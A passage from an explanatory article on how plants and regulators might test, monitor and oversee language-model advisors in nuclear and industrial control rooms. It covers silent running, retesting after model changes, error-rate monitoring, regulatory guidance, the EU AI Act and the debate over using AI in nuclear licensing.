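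In earlier studies at the same facility, a formerly licensed operator on the research team played the senior operator. This kept events similar from one crew to the next, since real crews can reach a good outcome in many ways. To test an advisor, a plant would also need some trials with complete crews, because a real senior operator might catch the bad advice.

### Silent running

After simulator tests, the advisor can run alongside the working plant with its answers hidden from the control room. An engineer elsewhere follows each event and types the questions an operator might ask. Afterwards, reviewers compare the answers with what turned out to be wrong with the plant. The crew's diagnosis may have been wrong, so it isn't a safe reference.

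Silent running exposes the advisor to real sensor noise, late data and badly written log entries, which test scenarios tend to leave out. But abnormal events are rare. If a reactor has five suitable events a year, it would take 60 years to collect 300. At that rate, all 94 US reactors together would have about 470 a year, so a shared trial could reach 300 in roughly eight months. Pooling works well for measuring language model errors, because the plants share the model. It works less well for search errors, because each station has its own documents, and one badly labelled archive would barely affect the pooled error rate.

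### Retesting and monitoring

A test result applies to one combination of model, instructions, search index and documents. Changing any of them can introduce new errors, even if the overall error rate stays the same. For example, an advisor might get 30 of 1,000 questions wrong both before and after an update, but 20 of the later errors might be on questions it used to get right. Staff who had learned where the advisor tends to fail would then have to learn its new weak spots. The plant should therefore compare answers to each question before and after a change.

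How much the plant retests can depend on what changed. When engineers revise one procedure, the plant can retest the questions that cite it, plus some that should cite it but don't. When the language model is replaced, the plant needs to run the full set of questions and some new ones, and perhaps more crew trials if the answers look or read differently. Suppliers would have to stop replacing models without notice, and the plant would need a working copy of the old version in case the new one fails.

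Operators' questions and the plant itself will change over time, even without any deliberate change, so somebody has to keep marking a sample of answers. Small samples are slow to reveal a problem. Suppose engineers mark 50 answers a week and the error rate doubles from 2% to 4%. Over ten weeks they would expect 20 errors instead of 10. If they raise an alarm at 16 or more, they have about an 84% chance of noticing the change and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If ten weeks is too long to wait, they have to mark more answers each week. They should also investigate any single error that could have caused serious harm.

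### What the regulators ask

As of early December 2026, none of the main regulatory texts or safety standards appears to set a maximum error rate for an AI advisor. They mostly tell plants to manage the risk, document the tests and keep people in charge.

The most direct advice for industrial plants in general is in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US agency CISA issued with eight partners from the US and six other countries. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants. They want operators to test AI on dedicated equipment first, then on realistic non-production systems, and only then in the working plant. They also want operators to know when a system tends to fail, compare its false alarms with how often the fault really occurs, and set thresholds for going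 back to systems without AI. CISA and its partners say suppliers should disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice.

The plant has to choose those thresholds itself. Voluntary guidance from CISA and its partners includes a fictional example about predicting generator failures, with targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. But the example sets no numerical limit on false alarms and requires only that they be rare and informative.

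For nuclear plants, the closest text is *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC). The regulators sort AI systems by how serious a failure would be and how independently the AI acts. When a failure could be serious, it matters most whether people can check the output before anyone acts on it. They could do so if an advisor were helping with a slow pump-seal fault. With two minutes to a reactor trip, the same advisor would be closer to an autonomous system because nobody would have time to check its output.

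The three regulators note that no specific standard covers an AI system that helps control-room operators make decisions. They would expect the plant to find the nearest standards for control rooms and software, identify the gaps, and cover them with other safeguards. They also prefer the simplest technology that can do the job.

In a paper that is neither a requirement nor formal guidance, CNSC, ONR and NRC write that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, and that testing alone can't give significant assurance for most AI systems. This is consistent with the 3/*n* formula, which bounds the error rate only for questions drawn from the same population as the test. Nobody can draw a random sample of all the events a reactor might have. The bound is still useful for rejecting bad advisors, but a regulator can reasonably refuse to accept it as a complete safety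 argument.

The NRC has since published a review of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. It concluded in October 2024 that the existing framework was generally sufficient for AI, though some areas might need clarification. Nuclear Engineering International lists gaps from a review of the guides, including safety-related software, training and human factors. One gap concerns "digital advisors" that could track rules and recommend actions in radiation safety. The guides imply that only certified professionals may carry out certain tasks in that field.

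Much of the agency's current AI work concerns its own staff. It is working with the French regulator ASNR and the German research organisation GRS on using language software in nuclear oversight, and the US part deals with event reports. At a workshop in September 2026, its chief AI officer described success as inspectors spending less time on administration and reviewers finding information faster, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. A refreshed strategy is due within months. (Since an executive order of 29 September 2026, the NRC has been replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" on its pages. It means the same technology.)

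In Sweden and Finland, nuclear plants decide whether an advisor is reliable enough. Sütfeld and Thore (2025), in *On-Premise AI Solutions for Nordic Nuclear Applications*, found that national and European nuclear rules don't refer to particular technologies. Each licence holder sets up a group to judge new software against general legal requirements for safety and security.

### The EU AI Act and functional-safety standards

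The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of electricity, gas, heating and water supply. Safety components include parts whose failure endangers people or property. An advisor that recommends actions during an abnormal event at a power station could well qualify, while a tool for finding maintenance manuals probably would not. Chemical plants are not on this part of the list, although rules for machinery and other products may cover some of their AI systems.

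The Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep technical records, provide automatic logs and design for human oversight. It also requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but leaves suppliers to declare the figures and the measures in the instructions for use. Companies that use the systems must assign competent people to oversee them and must monitor how they perform. Those people should also be able to stay aware of automation bias. Bye asks whether people can oversee a system without insight into how it reached its answer, and the Act's wording is too general to settle that.

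The version passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems on this list. A plant should check the amended text before relying on either date.

Functional-safety standards set numerical limits on failure, but these apply to automatic protection. Under IEC 61511, the international standard for the process industries, a safety function at the lowest safety integrity level may fail between one in 100 and one in ten of the times it is needed. Each higher level is ten times stricter.

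Testing alone couldn't qualify an advisor for even the lowest level. Statistically, 29 tests without a failure would be enough to rule out a failure rate of 10%. But the standard also requires control over how engineers specify, write and change the software, and nobody can trace a language model's answer back to a written specification in the usual way. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report, gives guidance on how AI could fit into functional safety but sets no error limit. The plant would do better to claim no risk reduction from the advisor in its safety calculations.

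### The argument over AI in licensing

The AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticizes large AI companies, calls for a federal ban on generative AI in nuclear permitting, the process by which a reactor gets approval. The institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* cites high rates of wrong answers and hallucinations, and a tendency to overgeneralize scientific conclusions. It mainly argues that even minute errors can compromise safety margins.

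The evidence on error rates is weaker than the argument about margins. One of the cited works tests short factual questions that models answer from memory, but licensing tools normally retrieve documents. Retrieval cut hallucinations sharply in the RADIANT-LLM tests, but it doesn't remove serious errors. The first draft of the Idaho State University safety report still described the wrong kind of fuel.

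The industry doesn't appear to have answered the call for a ban directly. It argues instead that AI saves time and that experts review its output. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* describes a trial in which AI turned a safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in one day, compared with four to six weeks for a team of people. Nicholas Buggs, an NRC official, said at a symposium that month that subject experts are involved throughout and always validate the output.

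FedScoop gives no count of errors in the 208 pages. If each page held 20 factual claims and 1% were wrong, reviewers would have about 42 errors to find among 4,160 claims. If they caught 90% of those errors, about four would remain. Whether AI saves time without lowering quality therefore depends on how long a thorough check takes, which a comparison of drafting times leaves out.

Licensing and operations carry different risks. Reviewers have weeks to check an application, while operators may have minutes. But an error in a design or safety limit can remain for years before an event reveals it. A ban on AI in permitting would also not apply to the advisors that operators use.

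The AI Now Institute's other objection is about who decides what risk is acceptable. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) opposes recent US moves to loosen radiation protection rules, and objects to AI companies and the defence department influencing how much nuclear risk the public should bear. It argues that elected representatives, regulators and expert consensus should set such thresholds. This argument about radiation also applies to advisors, because as long as no regulator sets an error limit, the plant or its supplier will choose one, and both have a financial interest in the result. A plant could partly answer this objection by publishing its limit, its test questions and every failure, and by having people outside the company mark the answers.

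Neither author opposes nuclear power. In an interview quoted in AI Now Institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants*, Guerra attributes nuclear power's safety to the time people spend on licensing and on learning from what goes wrong.
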